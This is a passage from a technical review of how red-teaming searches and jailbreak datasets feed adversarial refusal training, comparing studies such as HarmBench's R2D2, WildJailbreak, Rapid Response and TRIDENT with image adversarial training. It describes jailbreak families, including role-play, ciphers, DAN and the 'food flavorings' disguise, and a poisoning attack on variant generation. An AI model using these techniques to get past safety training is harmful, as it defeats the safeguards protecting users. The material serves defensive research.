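| Embedding changes only | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Diffusion prompts only | 20% | 13% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT (both) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

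Best-of-N tries 1,000 versions of a request with scrambled words, odd capitals and altered characters. MixAT is an earlier defence that combines embedding changes with attacks such as GCG. The "any attack" column counts a goal as broken if at least one attack succeeded. This includes repeated sampling of the undisguised request, which has no column of its own here.

DAT did far better than the next-best method by that worst-case measure, at 36% against 77%, and at 18% against 75% on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. But for MixAT and for embedding changes alone, the "any attack" figure is the same as the one for inpainting. DAT's advantage therefore comes almost entirely from resisting the kind of attack it trained on. It did slightly worse than embedding changes alone against GCG and slightly better against PAIR.

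Similarly, the model trained on diffusion prompts without embedding changes resisted inpainting better than any other in the table, yet Best-of-N still succeeded on 88% of goals. Training on varied prompts from one source taught the model to refuse more prompts from that source, but gave it almost no protection against scrambled text. Hu and colleagues measured the gain from 1 to 16 prompts only with inpainting, so their result probably overstates how much the extra prompts improve robustness to other attacks.

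All the adversarially trained models became more robust but also refused more harmless requests. Before training, Llama3-8B answered 66.0% of XSTest's harmless requests. DAT reduced this to 46.4%, as did training with embedding changes alone. On Qwen2.5-14B, the share answered fell from 74.8% to 46.4% with DAT, compared with 54.4% for embedding changes alone and 38.8% for MixAT.

The table gives 32% for inpainting against DAT, but the comparison of 1 and 16 prompts gives 22%, even though Hu and colleagues describe the 16-prompt model as the same model. They don't explain the discrepancy. The most likely reason is that the two figures come from models with different trade-offs between safety and helpfulness. The models in the comparison answered only around 40% of the XSTest requests, and a model that refuses more is usually harder to break. The fall from 54% to 22% is still informative because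 the two models compared refused harmless requests about equally often.

### Why one prompt is not the same as the first success

Hu and colleagues made 1,000 attempts at every goal, whether they kept one prompt or 16, so their experiment tests the retention rule but not the stopping rule. A developer who has already made 1,000 attempts should clearly keep more than one success, but it doesn't follow that a developer who stopped after four attempts should have made more.

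The single prompt was also the best of 1,000, whereas a search that stops early keeps whatever happened to work first. A first success will usually be weaker, so a model trained on first successes might resist fewer than 46% of the attacks. That is a guess, however. The test of prompt quality compared the best prompts with failures, and never compared strong successes with marginal ones. (With image classifiers, stronger attacks don't always make better training examples.)

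Hu and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument for better coverage. Suppose that $q(x\mid y)$ is the real distribution of prompts x that lead to a harmful response y, and $p(x\mid y)$ is the generator's. The total variation distance between them is the largest difference in the probability they give to any set of prompts. If this distance is at most ε on average over harmful responses, and the loss always lies between −M and M, then

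$$|R_{\text{pop}}-R_{\text{diff}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

$R_{\text{pop}}$ is the average worst-case loss over real prompts, and $R_{\text{diff}}$ is the same average over the generator's prompts. $R_{\text{diff}}$ is therefore a good training target when the generator closely imitates real prompts.

Suppose that ciphers make up 10% of the real prompts for every harmful response, and the generator never writes one. Then ε is at least 0.1, and the two averages could differ by as much as 0.2M, a tenth of the loss's range. Drawing more prompts from the generator wouldn't tighten the bound, because the bound doesn't depend on the number of prompts. Hu and colleagues cite the gain from 1 to 16 prompts as evidence for the theorem, but that gain comes from sampling one generator more thoroughly. The theorem is about how closely the generator's prompts match real ones, and a red-teamer whose attacker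 writes only role-play prompts won't improve that match by searching longer.

### One attack expanded into a thousand

Another way to get more attacks is to vary one that has already succeeded. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested this as a way for developers to respond to new jailbreaks they see in use. They took six attack strategies, including PAIR, ciphers and many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with examples of a model complying with harmful requests. For each strategy, they showed a language model one successful attack and asked it to summarise the method, then write an attack of the same kind for a different goal. They repeated this to get 1,000 variants per strategy.

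The best of their five defences was an input classifier, Llama Guard 2, which they trained further on the attacks, the variants and an equal number of harmless prompts. Averaged over three target models, it reduced the success rate of new attacks by 99.6% when they used the same strategies and by 93.6% when they used altered versions of those strategies.

Peng and colleagues also varied the number of variants while keeping the training set the same size, repeating examples when there were too few. After training on only the six original attacks, the average attack success rate across both kinds of test was 12%. With 1,000 variants per strategy, it was about 1.3%. As in Hu and colleagues' experiment, adding new examples helped much more than repeating an old one. Which model wrote the variants mattered less. Using the strongest model instead of the weakest reduced the attacks' success by about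 40%, and not every step up in capability helped.

These are impressive results from six attacks, but someone had to find those six first, and they covered every strategy in the test. The altered versions were close variants of the originals. For instance, the classifier trained on attacks in the Caesar cipher and in ASCII number codes, and the test used Morse code. If a search that stops at the first success finds only role-plays, expanding them will produce thousands more role-plays but no ciphers.

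Blocking attacks with a classifier is also easier than training a model to refuse them. A classifier can recognise an attack by its style, so it matters little whether its training examples would have worked. Peng and colleagues had about 6,000 attacks from six strategies, so they evidently kept nearly all the variants without testing them on the target. Some variants no longer made the original request. One was meant to request instructions for a bomb but instead requested instructions for a device to warn the neighbourhood of an emergency. In refusal training, an example like that would teach the model to refuse a harmless request.

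Peng and colleagues report that refusals of ordinary chat messages increased only slightly. They set the classifier's threshold to keep refusals at their earlier level, and they acknowledge that training on harmless messages from the same collection as the test messages probably helped.

*Rapid Poison* (2026) exposed a weakness in the expansion step. An attacker who slips a tampered example into the observed attacks can corrupt the variants, in this case so badly that the classifier blocked 98% of harmless requests on a chosen subject. Using a model trained to resist planted instructions to write the variants reduced this to 0%, but according to the paper, automated attacks will probably find ways around that defense.

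Training on more variants of a prompt may not help a classifier that reads only the input if the prompt alone contains too little evidence of an attack. Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers* describes jailbreaks that disguise dangerous chemicals as "food flavorings", so that the prompt and the response each look innocent alone. Anthropic replaced its separate input and output classifiers with one that reads the response together with the prompt.

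### Many attacks of one kind

Robust Refusal Dynamic Defense (R2D2) takes the opposite approach and trains on thousands of attacks from a single family, GCG. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced R2D2 alongside a benchmark of 18 attack methods. Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 attacks and improved them throughout training, because building one GCG attack from scratch took 20 minutes on a model of the size they trained. At each of 500 training steps, they drew eight attacks from the pool, ran five rounds of GCG on each against the current model, and trained the model to refuse the results. Every 50 steps, they replaced 20% of the pool to keep it varied. The model therefore trained on about 4,000 updated attacks, or about 22 for each place in the pool.

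GCG succeeded on 69.5% of goals against Zephyr 7B, a comparable model without this training, and on 5.5% against the R2D2 model. Human-written jailbreaks fell from 66.0% to 13.6% and AutoDAN from 75.0% to 17.0%, although neither was in the training data. But PAIR still succeeded on 48.0% of goals, compared with 58.8% against Zephyr, and TAP on 60.8%, down from 66.5%. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that robustness may only generalise if a model is trained on several different attacks.

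The results may be uneven because the attacks change the request in different ways. GCG adds a string of characters to it, and human-written jailbreaks place it inside a template, so both leave the original wording in the prompt. PAIR and TAP rewrite the request itself. A model that had learned to recognise harmful requests in their usual wording would resist GCG and templates but miss the rewritten versions. Zephyr had no training to refuse harmful requests and complied with about 65% of them even when they were not disguised, so part of the improvement may come from learning to refuse at all.

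Even the protection against GCG may be fragile. Lan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, repeated R2D2 on Mistral-7B and tested the model at several points in training. After 50 steps, no GCG attack succeeded, but the model also refused every safe request in XSTest and gave no useful answer to any of 60 ordinary prompts. By step 500, it refused only 22.8% of the safe requests, but new GCG attacks made against that version succeeded 61.3% of the time. A fixed set of older GCG attacks succeeded only 25.0% of the time, so a developer who tested only with stored attacks would have measured less than half the success rate of new ones.

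This conflicts with the 5.5% in *HarmBench*, which also comes from attacks made against the finished model. Lan and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and ran the procedure once, which might account for the difference. Either way, training on thousands of GCG attacks didn't reliably protect a model even against new GCG attacks.

### Many kinds of attack

*WildTeaming at Scale* supplied much more varied training data. Its dataset, WildJailbreak, has 82,728 disguised attacks built from about 50,000 direct harmful requests, an average of about 1.7 per request. Each attack combines two to seven tactics drawn at random from about 5,700 that real chatbot users had tried. The dataset also contains harmless requests, some direct and some that look like jailbreaks.

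*WildTeaming at Scale* trained copies of Llama 2 7B on general instructions plus different parts of WildJailbreak. Without any safety data, the dataset's own test attacks succeeded 71.0% of the time. Adding only direct requests, both harmful and harmless, reduced this to 57.5%, while adding only disguised requests reduced it to 2.5%. Learning to refuse a direct request evidently does little to help a model recognise the same request in disguise. Training on disguised requests didn't fully carry over to direct ones either, as that model complied with 20.8% of direct harmful requests in *HarmBench*, compared with 1.9% for the model trained on direct requests.

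Training was also tested against DAN ("Do Anything Now") attacks, a set of human-written jailbreaks from outside the dataset. These succeeded 66.0% of the time without safety data, 43.7% after training on direct requests, and 16.0% after training on disguised requests together with harmless lookalikes. Without the lookalikes, training on disguised requests left the DAN success rate at 44.3%, and the model also refused 54.8% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. A developer who spends the whole budget on finding more attacks and none on harmless lookalikes may therefore gain much less than expected.

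These comparisons show that the kind of attack in the data matters, but they don't vary the number of attack families or the number of attacks per goal. WildJailbreak shows that a dataset with fewer than two attacks per goal can work well if it has enough goals and tactics. Its filters removed prompts that had drifted from the harmful request, but didn't check whether the rest worked on any model. Its good results therefore seem to conflict with Hu and colleagues' finding that training on failed prompts helps little. The two may be compatible, since the 16 worst of 1,000 prompts are an extreme selection, and many may have failed because they had little to do with the goal.

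In *TRIDENT*, Wu, Mao and colleagues (2025) came closer to isolating the effect of variety. They trained three copies of Llama-3.1-8B on the same harmful requests. In one training set they put every request in the past tense, and in another they rewrote every request with ReNeLLM, which paraphrases a request and hides it in a task such as completing code. The third set mixed six methods, including those two, with one method per request. They counted an attack as successful only if a judge gave the response the highest harm score.

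| Test | No safety training | Past tense only | ReNeLLM only | Six methods mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Past-tense attacks | 41% | 12% | 20% | 3% |
| Persona attacks | 44% | 49% | 36% | 9% |
| DAN | 49% | 30% | 26% | 20% |
| JailbreakV | 45% | 28% | 24% | 19% |

The model trained on the mixed data did best in every test, even against past-tense attacks, the only kind one of the other models had trained on. The gap was largest for persona attacks, which ask the model to play a character, but these were among the six methods in the mixed set and absent from the other two sets. DAN and JailbreakV are better tests of whether robustness generalises because they are separate collections of jailbreaks. On both, training on the mixed data gave results five or six points better than training on ReNeLLM alone.

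Some of that advantage may come from filtering rather than variety. The mixed set used a disguised request only if it had got past Llama-3.1-8B's defences, while Wu and colleagues describe no such check for the two single-method sets. If training on successful attacks helps more than training on failed ones, as Hu and colleagues found, this check alone would favour the mixed set.

*TRIDENT* also kept only one attack per request. This is almost as sparing as stopping at the first success, but Wu and colleagues chose the method at random for each request instead of starting with the most effective one. With thousands of requests, the dataset still included all six methods. Keeping one attack per goal needn't produce narrow data, as long as the choice of attack doesn't favour one family.

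### When variants can replace further search

Once a developer has one working example from an attack family, they can make variants of it instead of searching for more. This is likely to take far fewer attempts. Suppose that an attacker has a 1% chance per attempt of breaking a goal with a cipher, as in the earlier example, so that each new cipher success takes 100 attempts on average. If half the variants of a known cipher attack work, another success takes only two on average. The developer can also adapt the attack to goals that the search first broke in another way, which adds combinations of family and goal that are missing from the data when the search stops early.

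So what matters is whether the first successes include every important family. If a family accounts for a share s of first successes, the chance that n broken goals include no example of it is $(1-s)^n$, assuming that the goals are alike and independent. To have a 95% chance of at least one example, a developer needs

$$n\ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-s)}\ \approx\ \frac{3}{s}$$

This comes to 74 goals for a family that supplies 4% of first successes and 299 for one that supplies 1%. A developer with a few hundred goals can therefore stop at the first success for each goal and expand the attacks it finds, at least when the attacker picks its methods at random.

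The plan works less well if the attacker always tries its best method first, as in the earlier example with five role-play attempts followed by five translations. For a 95% chance of at least one working translation, a developer who stops early needs about 48 goals and 230 queries, while one who makes every attempt needs 15 goals and 150 queries. In this case, stopping early takes more queries even if the developer wants just one example to expand.

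The developer also has to write a set number of variants for each family of attack. If the first 100 successes are 80 role-plays, 16 translations and 4 ciphers, writing ten variants of each success leaves role-play at 80% of the data. Peng and colleagues avoided this by writing 1,000 variants for every strategy, which was easy because they already knew which strategy each attack used. A developer with unlabelled successes would have to sort them by family first.

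For refusal training, each variant is also worth testing on the target before it is stored. This takes one query per variant and removes those that no longer work, though a judge can still mistake a harmless response for a success. Peng and colleagues' classifier and the models trained on WildJailbreak did well without this check, but neither result shows that unchecked variants of a single success are as good for refusal training as separate successes. Finding out would require training one model on 16 working variants of the first success for each goal and another on 16 successes per goal from a longer search, then testing both against attack families absent from their training data.

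## Whether stronger attacks make better training examples

Continuing the search after the first success can produce stronger attacks for each goal, as well as more of them. The first successful attack may work only occasionally or draw a response that barely counts as harmful. But when researchers tested with image classifiers whether stronger attacks make better training examples, the strongest attack was not always the best one to train on.

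### Stopping a gradient attack early

The usual attack in adversarial training for images is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a photograph, sometimes with a little random noise, and repeats the same step K times:

$$x^{(t+1)}=\Pi\big(x^{(t)}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{(t)},y))\big)$$

The gradient ∇ shows whether making each pixel brighter or darker would raise the loss. Each step uses only the gradient's sign, so every pixel moves by the same small amount, α. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved more than a fixed bound, ε, from its original value. Standard adversarial training takes all K steps, even if the classifier gets the image wrong after two.

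Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger*, argued that the later steps can do harm. Their method, friendly adversarial training, checks the classifier's answer after each step. The attack continues while the answer is right, up to K steps. Once the answer is wrong, it takes τ more steps and stops. Setting τ to 0 stops the attack at the first success, and setting it to K restores the standard attack. Unlike PAIR, the method also trains on attacks that still fail after K steps.

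The argument against extra steps is that they can make images from different classes too similar inside the classifier. Just after an attack pushes a picture of a cat across the boundary between cats and dogs, a small adjustment to the boundary would put the picture back on the right side. After several more steps, the classifier's inner layers may represent it much like an ordinary dog. Its training label is still "cat", so the classifier has to separate images it represents similarly, and may misclassify real dogs as a result. Zhang and colleagues call this cross-over mixture. They tested for it in a small network trained on two classes from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. Running all twenty steps of PGD left the two classes heavily mixed in the network's seventh layer, while stopping at the first error kept them mostly apart.

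On all ten classes, with each pixel allowed to change by at most 8/255 of its range, a larger network trained this way correctly classified 89.3% of unaltered images (its clean accuracy) and 46.1% of images altered by a 20-step PGD attack (its robust accuracy). Standard adversarial training achieved 87.3% and 45.8%. Early stopping seemed to improve clean accuracy by two percentage points without reducing robustness.

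Zhang and colleagues could also double the perturbation bound during training. This gave 87.0% clean accuracy, about the same as standard training, and 49.9% robust accuracy, four points higher. Standard training works poorly with larger bounds because they let each attack overshoot further. In tests on a smaller network, the robust accuracy of standard training dropped sharply once the bound passed about 15/255.

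However, stopping at the very first error (τ = 0) gave higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy than τ = 1. In a separate test on two small networks, robust accuracy rose until τ reached about 2 and then levelled off, while clean accuracy kept falling. So even in the strongest case for stopping early, the first successful attack was slightly too weak to give the best robust accuracy, and one or two more steps were enough to fix that.

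### How the method did under a stronger test

A 20-step PGD attack is a weak test for a network trained on PGD. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) combines four attacks into a stronger test, AutoAttack. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically, one looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and one uses random search without gradients.

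*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (Pang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) used AutoAttack to compare models trained with full and early-stopped attacks under the same training settings. It tested three early-stopping schedules, each raising τ by one at two points during training. The ranges below cover all three schedules.

| Network | Training attack | Clean accuracy | After 10-step PGD | After AutoAttack |
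|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Full | 82.5% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| ResNet-18 | Stopped early | 85.7–86.6% | 52.7–53.2% | 46.0–46.6% |
| WRN-34-10 | Full | 86.1% | 56.6% | 52.2% |
| WRN-34-10 | Stopped early | 88.3–88.8% | 55.5–56.4% | 49.4–50.2% |

Early stopping raised clean accuracy by two to four points but lowered robust accuracy. The loss was about one point at most when measured with PGD, and between two and three points with AutoAttack, the stronger test.

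Two results are more favourable to early stopping. The model that Zhang and colleagues released scored 53.5% under AutoAttack, close to the best published figure at the time for networks trained without extra data. In *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples*, Yang, Kong and Kim (2023) added early-stopped attacks to two other training methods and reported that both benefited.

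The released model is weaker evidence than the side-by-side runs in the table, because scores from different papers also reflect different training settings. Pang and colleagues found that a slight change in weight decay, a penalty on large weights, could lower robust accuracy by more than seven points. By changing this setting alone, they raised the score of an older method, TRADES, from 53.1% to 54.3%. Zhang and colleagues also took their figures for standard training from another paper. The side-by-side runs show a trade-off.

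### Why this carries over only in part

Friendly adversarial training attacks each image afresh every time it comes up, using the network's current weights. Zhang and colleagues found that the number of steps needed to fool the network rose as training went on, so the first successful attack becomes stronger over time under the same stopping rule. A jailbreak stored for training a language model, however, keeps its original wording. If it barely worked on the old model, a few updates may be enough to make the model refuse it, and further training on it will teach the model little.

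Successive steps of PGD follow one path away from the original image, so stopping early loses only a stronger version of the same change. Stopping a language-model search early could lose a different kind of attack, because the next success might be a translation of the request rather than a better role-play. The CIFAR-10 results don't measure the effect of missing other kinds of attack, because the full and early-stopped attacks both follow the same path.

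Cross-over mixture has a partial counterpart in language. An attacker that keeps rewriting a prompt may drift so far from the goal that the request becomes harmless, as happened with some of Peng and colleagues' variants. Training a model to refuse such prompts causes over-refusal, much as overshooting lowers clean accuracy. The counterpart is only partial because a more effective jailbreak isn't necessarily closer to a harmless prompt. A request for a bomb recipe is still harmful however reliably it gets an answer, whereas the extra PGD steps that raise the loss also move the image in among those of the other class.

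A red-teamer could imitate a small τ by letting the attacker refine each successful prompt for another round or two and keeping the version that works best. The image results suggest that most of the benefit would come quickly, but they can't show whether the extra queries would be better used to look for a second attack of a different kind.

### Training on the examples a model gets most wrong

Friendly adversarial training changes how strong each attack is. Hard-example mining instead starts with a large pool of examples and trains on those with the highest loss. It works well in object detection, where a program draws boxes around objects in a photograph and nearly all the candidate boxes contain only background.

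In *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016) used two photographs per training step, which together had about 4,000 candidate regions. They computed the loss on every region, then updated the network using only the 128 with the highest losses. On the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark, this raised mean average precision, a standard measure of detection accuracy, from 67.2% to 69.9%. Training on 2,048 regions per step without selecting the hard ones reached 68.7%. On MS COCO, a more difficult benchmark, the method raised the score from 19.7% to 22.6%.

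Overlapping regions tend to have similar losses, so the 128 regions with the highest loss could easily have been many views of a few objects. Shrivastava and colleagues therefore kept the region with the highest loss, removed any others that overlapped it heavily, and repeated this with the regions that remained. A developer who ranks jailbreaks by strength needs a similar safeguard. AutoDAN's successful attacks on a given goal were almost identical, so training on the 16 strongest would be much like training on one attack 16 times.

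Mining also requires more examples than training will use. Shrivastava and colleagues could discard about 97% of their regions, but a search that stops at the first success leaves only one attack per goal, so there is nothing to select from.

### When the hardest examples do harm

The hardest examples can also ruin training, as the face-recognition system FaceNet shows. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a network to turn each photograph into a list of 128 numbers, so that photographs of the same person would end up close together. Each training example has three photographs: an anchor a, another picture p of the same person, and a picture n of someone else, called the negative. If d is the squared distance between two photographs, the loss is

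$$\max\big(0,\; d(a,p)-d(a,n)+0.2\big)$$

The loss reaches zero once the other person's photograph is at least 0.2 farther from the anchor than the matching one. The hardest negative is the photograph of another person that the network places closest to the anchor. Early in training, that photograph is often closer to the anchor than the matching one, which makes the loss greater than 0.2. The network can then reduce the loss to exactly 0.2 by giving every face the same numbers, since both distances become zero. Schroff and colleagues warn that choosing the hardest negatives can make a network collapse in this way.

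They fixed this by using semi-hard negatives, which are farther from the anchor than the matching photograph is, but by less than 0.2. The loss on these is below 0.2, and giving every face the same numbers would raise it to 0.2. On a standard benchmark, the finished system was 99.63% accurate at identifying whether two photographs showed the same person, a record at the time.

Refusal training can also collapse, because a model can lower its loss on every jailbreak by refusing everything. Lan and colleagues' model nearly did this early in its training. Including harmless requests in the training data discourages this, because refusing them raises the model's loss.

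Schroff and colleagues also avoided searching the whole training set for the hardest examples, because mislabelled and badly photographed faces would have dominated the selection. They chose negatives from batches of about 1,800 photographs instead. Selecting jailbreaks by judge score carries a similar risk, since the highest-scoring prompts may include many that the judge scored wrongly.

Some correctly labelled examples are still beyond what a model can learn. Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) reported such examples in *Mind Your Outliers!*, a study of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses examples for people to label next. They tested eight methods with five models on four datasets of questions about pictures. Each run started with labels for 5% to 50% of the examples and retrained the model after adding each further 10%. Overall, the methods did no better than choosing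 examples at random.

To find out why, Karamcheti and colleagues tracked each model's confidence in the correct answers during training. On some groups of questions, confidence started low and stayed low. Some of these questions required reading text in the picture, such as "What is the first word on the black car?" Others needed outside knowledge or had several reasonable answers, such as "What is on the shelf?" Methods that selected questions based on uncertainty kept choosing these, and the models kept failing to learn them. The more of these questions the researchers removed from the pool, the fewer labels the methods needed to reach a given accuracy.

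Some jailbreaks may be unlearnable for a similar reason. If the "food flavorings" disguise leaves no other sign of harm in a prompt, a model can learn to refuse it only by memorising it or by refusing innocent questions about food. Developers can look for such cases by checking which stored attacks still succeed after several passes through the training data. A person should read those attacks before the red-teamer uses more queries to find similar ones.

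### Three things "hard" can mean

An attack may count as hard because it works reliably, because it took a long time to find, or because it is unlike the attacks already in the data. A longer search doesn't necessarily find attacks that are hard in all three senses.

Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, chose safety-training prompts by how often they drew harmful responses. They took 5,000 disguised harmful requests from WildJailbreak, sampled 64 responses to each request from the model they wanted to train, and had three judge models vote on every response. They kept prompts that worked at least once but not every time, because the training target was one of the model's own safe responses. This excluded only five prompts for Llama-3-8B and eight for Llama-3.2-3B.

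Gupta and colleagues then trained one copy of each model on the half of these prompts that worked most often and another on a random half. Both copies also trained on an equal number of harmless requests that look like jailbreaks.

| Model | Training prompts | Attack success rate (WildJailbreak) | Harmless lookalikes refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 11.5% | 22.4% |
| Llama-3-8B | Random half | 7.9% | 30.0% |
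| Llama-3-8B | Most reliable half | 5.1% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | None | 20.1% | 14.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Random half | 6.8% | 52.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Most reliable half | 3.4% | 66.2% |

Choosing the most reliable prompts lowered the attack success rate by about three percentage points, but it also raised the refusal rate on harmless lookalikes by 14 to 19 points. As with friendly adversarial training, stronger attacks made the models more robust but less useful for ordinary requests. When the training data contained no harmless lookalikes, the attack success rate fell to between 0.9% and 3.1%, and the choice of prompts made little difference to it. However, those models refused 79% to 91% of the lookalikes in the test.

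These results agree with Hu and colleagues' finding that the best of 1,000 prompts are much better training data than the worst. But Gupta and colleagues compared strong successes with a mixture of strong and weak ones, which is closer to the choice a red-teamer faces after a first success. They found a smaller benefit than Hu and colleagues did, along with a clear drawback.

Their counts also give a rough idea of how reliable a first success is. On Llama-3-8B, 2,393 of the 5,000 prompts worked at least once in 64 tries, but about half of those worked less than 10% of the time. Based on the midpoints of the published ranges, a red-teamer who tried each prompt once and kept the ones that worked would have kept about 500, and on average these would have worked about half the time on a second try. This kind of search already favours reliable attacks, because they are more likely to work on a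 single try.

Sampling each prompt 64 times and keeping every prompt that succeeded at least once would have had the opposite effect, because many of the extra prompts would have been weak and some might have been included only because of a judge's error.

The estimate for single tries applies to a fixed list of prompts. A search such as PAIR, which revises a prompt until the judge accepts it, could stop much closer to the judge's threshold. For a difficult goal, there may also be no prompt that works reliably. Retesting each accepted prompt a few times would show how reliably it works, and would take far fewer responses than sampling 64 for every candidate.

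The number of attempts it takes to find an attack mostly reflects the goal and the attacker, so an attack that took longer to find isn't necessarily stronger. For example, an attacker may find a translation attack late only because they tried role-play first.

If an attack needs only one step to make the classifier mislabel an image, that image is easy for the attacker but hard for the classifier. GAIR-AT, a training method that Yang and colleagues included in their comparisons, uses this to weight images. It gives almost full weight to images that the classifier mislabels within the first few steps and almost none to those it keeps labeling correctly until the end.

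On CIFAR-10, GAIR-AT reached 67.3% robust accuracy against a 20-step PGD attack, compared with 57.5% for standard adversarial training. Under AutoAttack, it reached only 46.4%, compared with 54.0%. Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to gradient masking, in which the gradients stop pointing towards attacks that still exist. GAIR-AT made the classifier harder to fool with PGD, the attack used to measure the steps, but easier to fool with other attacks. A developer who weights jailbreaks by how many queries PAIR needed could likewise make a model more resistant to PAIR but more vulnerable to other attacks.

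An attack from a family not yet in the training data may be valuable even if it is weak and was easy to find. But attacks that read differently may still produce similar activity inside the model. *Characterizing Model-Native Skills* compared families of jailbreaks by the model's internal activity at the point where it begins its answer, and found substantial overlap between families with quite different wording. When the training budget was small, choosing attacks to cover the range of this activity made training more efficient than choosing them for varied wording.

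Choosing examples that are very different from those already labelled isn't enough by itself, either. Core-Set selection, one of the methods Karamcheti and colleagues tested, does this and did no better than random choice.

A developer who ranks attacks by one of these properties may discard those that matter for another. Suppose a red-teamer has a role-play prompt that works every time and a cipher prompt that works once in 20 tries. If the data already contains hundreds of similar role-plays, another will add little, however reliable it is. The cipher prompt may be the only example of its family, and the developer could use it to write variants and keep the ones that work more often.

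## Training attackers to find different kinds of attack

After a role-play prompt succeeds, further searching will find a successful cipher prompt only if the attacker tries ciphers. Attackers trained by reinforcement learning often repeat what has already worked, so a longer search produces near-copies of the first success. Researchers have found several ways to make these attackers vary their prompts, but they have measured the variety far more often than they have tested whether it improves the training data.

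### Why a trained attacker repeats itself

Let π be the attacker, x its prompt and y the target's response. Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\;\mathbb{E}\big[R(y)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\big]$$

R(y) is the judge's score for how harmful the response is. The second term is a penalty that grows as the attacker's writing departs from that of $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the language model it started as. The penalty keeps the prompts readable, and β sets its weight.

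This formula doesn't reward the attacker for finding a second kind of attack. Suppose a role-play prompt works 95% of the time and a translation works 90% of the time. If the attacker writes the role-play with probability q and the translation otherwise, its expected reward, leaving out the penalty, is 0.95q + 0.90(1 − q). This is highest when q is 1, so training eliminates the translation even though it is nearly as good, a problem called mode collapse. Raising β restores some variety, but it also pulls the attacker back towards a model that was never good at attacking, and Hong and colleagues found that success dropped sharply.

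Lee, Kim and colleagues (2024) describe an extreme case of an attacker repeating itself in *Learning Diverse Attacks on Large Language Models for Robust Red-Teaming*. They used REINFORCE, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm, to train an attacker against Google's small model Gemma-2b-it, then sampled 1,024 prompts from it. About 98% of the prompts worked, but they were almost identical. When tried on ten other models, they worked 91% of the time on one and never on the other nine, three of which were also Gemma models. If the red-teamer had stopped at this attacker's first success, they would have missed only near-copies of the same prompt.

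### How to tell whether attacks differ

Researchers usually measure variety by the distance between prompts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that each represent a whole prompt. The distance between two prompts is one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, so it is close to 0 for paraphrases and close to 1 for unrelated texts. Researchers generally report the average over all pairs. Many also report Self-BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the prompts share.

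The average distance between pairs of prompts can be high even when most of the prompts are repeats. If a set contains 50 copies of one prompt and 50 copies of another, and the two prompts are 0.9 apart, the average distance is about 0.45. A set of 100 different prompts, each 0.4 from all the others, averages only 0.40, so this measure rates it as less diverse than the set with two repeated prompts.

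Counting clusters avoids that mistake. *Stable-GFlowNet* (Kwon, Baek et al., 2026) groups successful prompts whose similarity is above 0.7 and counts the groups, which would give 2 and 100 in this example. But the count depends on the clustering method. In one of the paper's tests, Jailbreak-R1, an attacker that reasons before it writes, succeeded 79 times. The 0.7 rule sorted those successes into 78 clusters, while HDBSCAN, which looks for dense groups and ignores isolated prompts, found only 8.

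Neither measure shows which harms the attacks cover. For example, an attacker might ask for an email that tricks bank customers into revealing their passwords, and then for a way to wind back a car's mileage before selling it. The two requests share almost no words and concern different subjects, so their embeddings are far apart. But both are requests for help with fraud, and neither is disguised. A hundred requests like these could score well on embedding distance while covering one harm category and no method of disguise.

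A simple alternative is categorical distance, which is 0 for two attacks in the same category and 1 otherwise. Its average is the chance that two randomly chosen attacks belong to different categories, which is 0 for the hundred fraud requests. It works equally well with attack families. A set of 80 role-plays, 16 translations and 4 ciphers scores about 0.33, and an even split would score about 0.67. However, someone has to choose the categories and label every attack. Counting tactics, as *WildTeaming at Scale* did, requires the same work but comes closer to measuring attack families than counting harm categories does.

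Kwon and colleagues found that the measures can disagree widely. When they prompted a language model with a few example attacks, its successful attacks scored 0.72 on embedding diversity but covered only three harm categories. Those from their own attacker scored 0.48 and covered seven. The comparison is rough because the prompted model had only 29 successes and their attacker had 976, and a larger sample is more likely to include a rare category.

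### Rewards for novelty

Hong and colleagues' remedy, curiosity-driven red-teaming, pays the attacker for writing something new. They add two terms to the objective:

$$R(y)-\beta\,D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})-\lambda_E\log\pi(x)+\sum_i\lambda_i B_i(x)$$

The term with $\lambda_E$ is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts the attacker was unlikely to write. The novelty rewards $B_i$ compare each prompt with every earlier one. One reward falls as the prompt shares more word sequences with earlier prompts, and the other falls as its meaning gets closer to theirs. The total reward for repeating a successful prompt therefore shrinks until a new prompt gets a higher one.

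In one of Hong and colleagues' tests, the attacker added a few words to the start of a film review so that GPT-2, an early language model, would continue it with toxic text. The novelty rewards produced much more varied attacks than ordinary reinforcement learning, at a similar success rate. Against models trained to follow instructions, they increased both variety and success rate.

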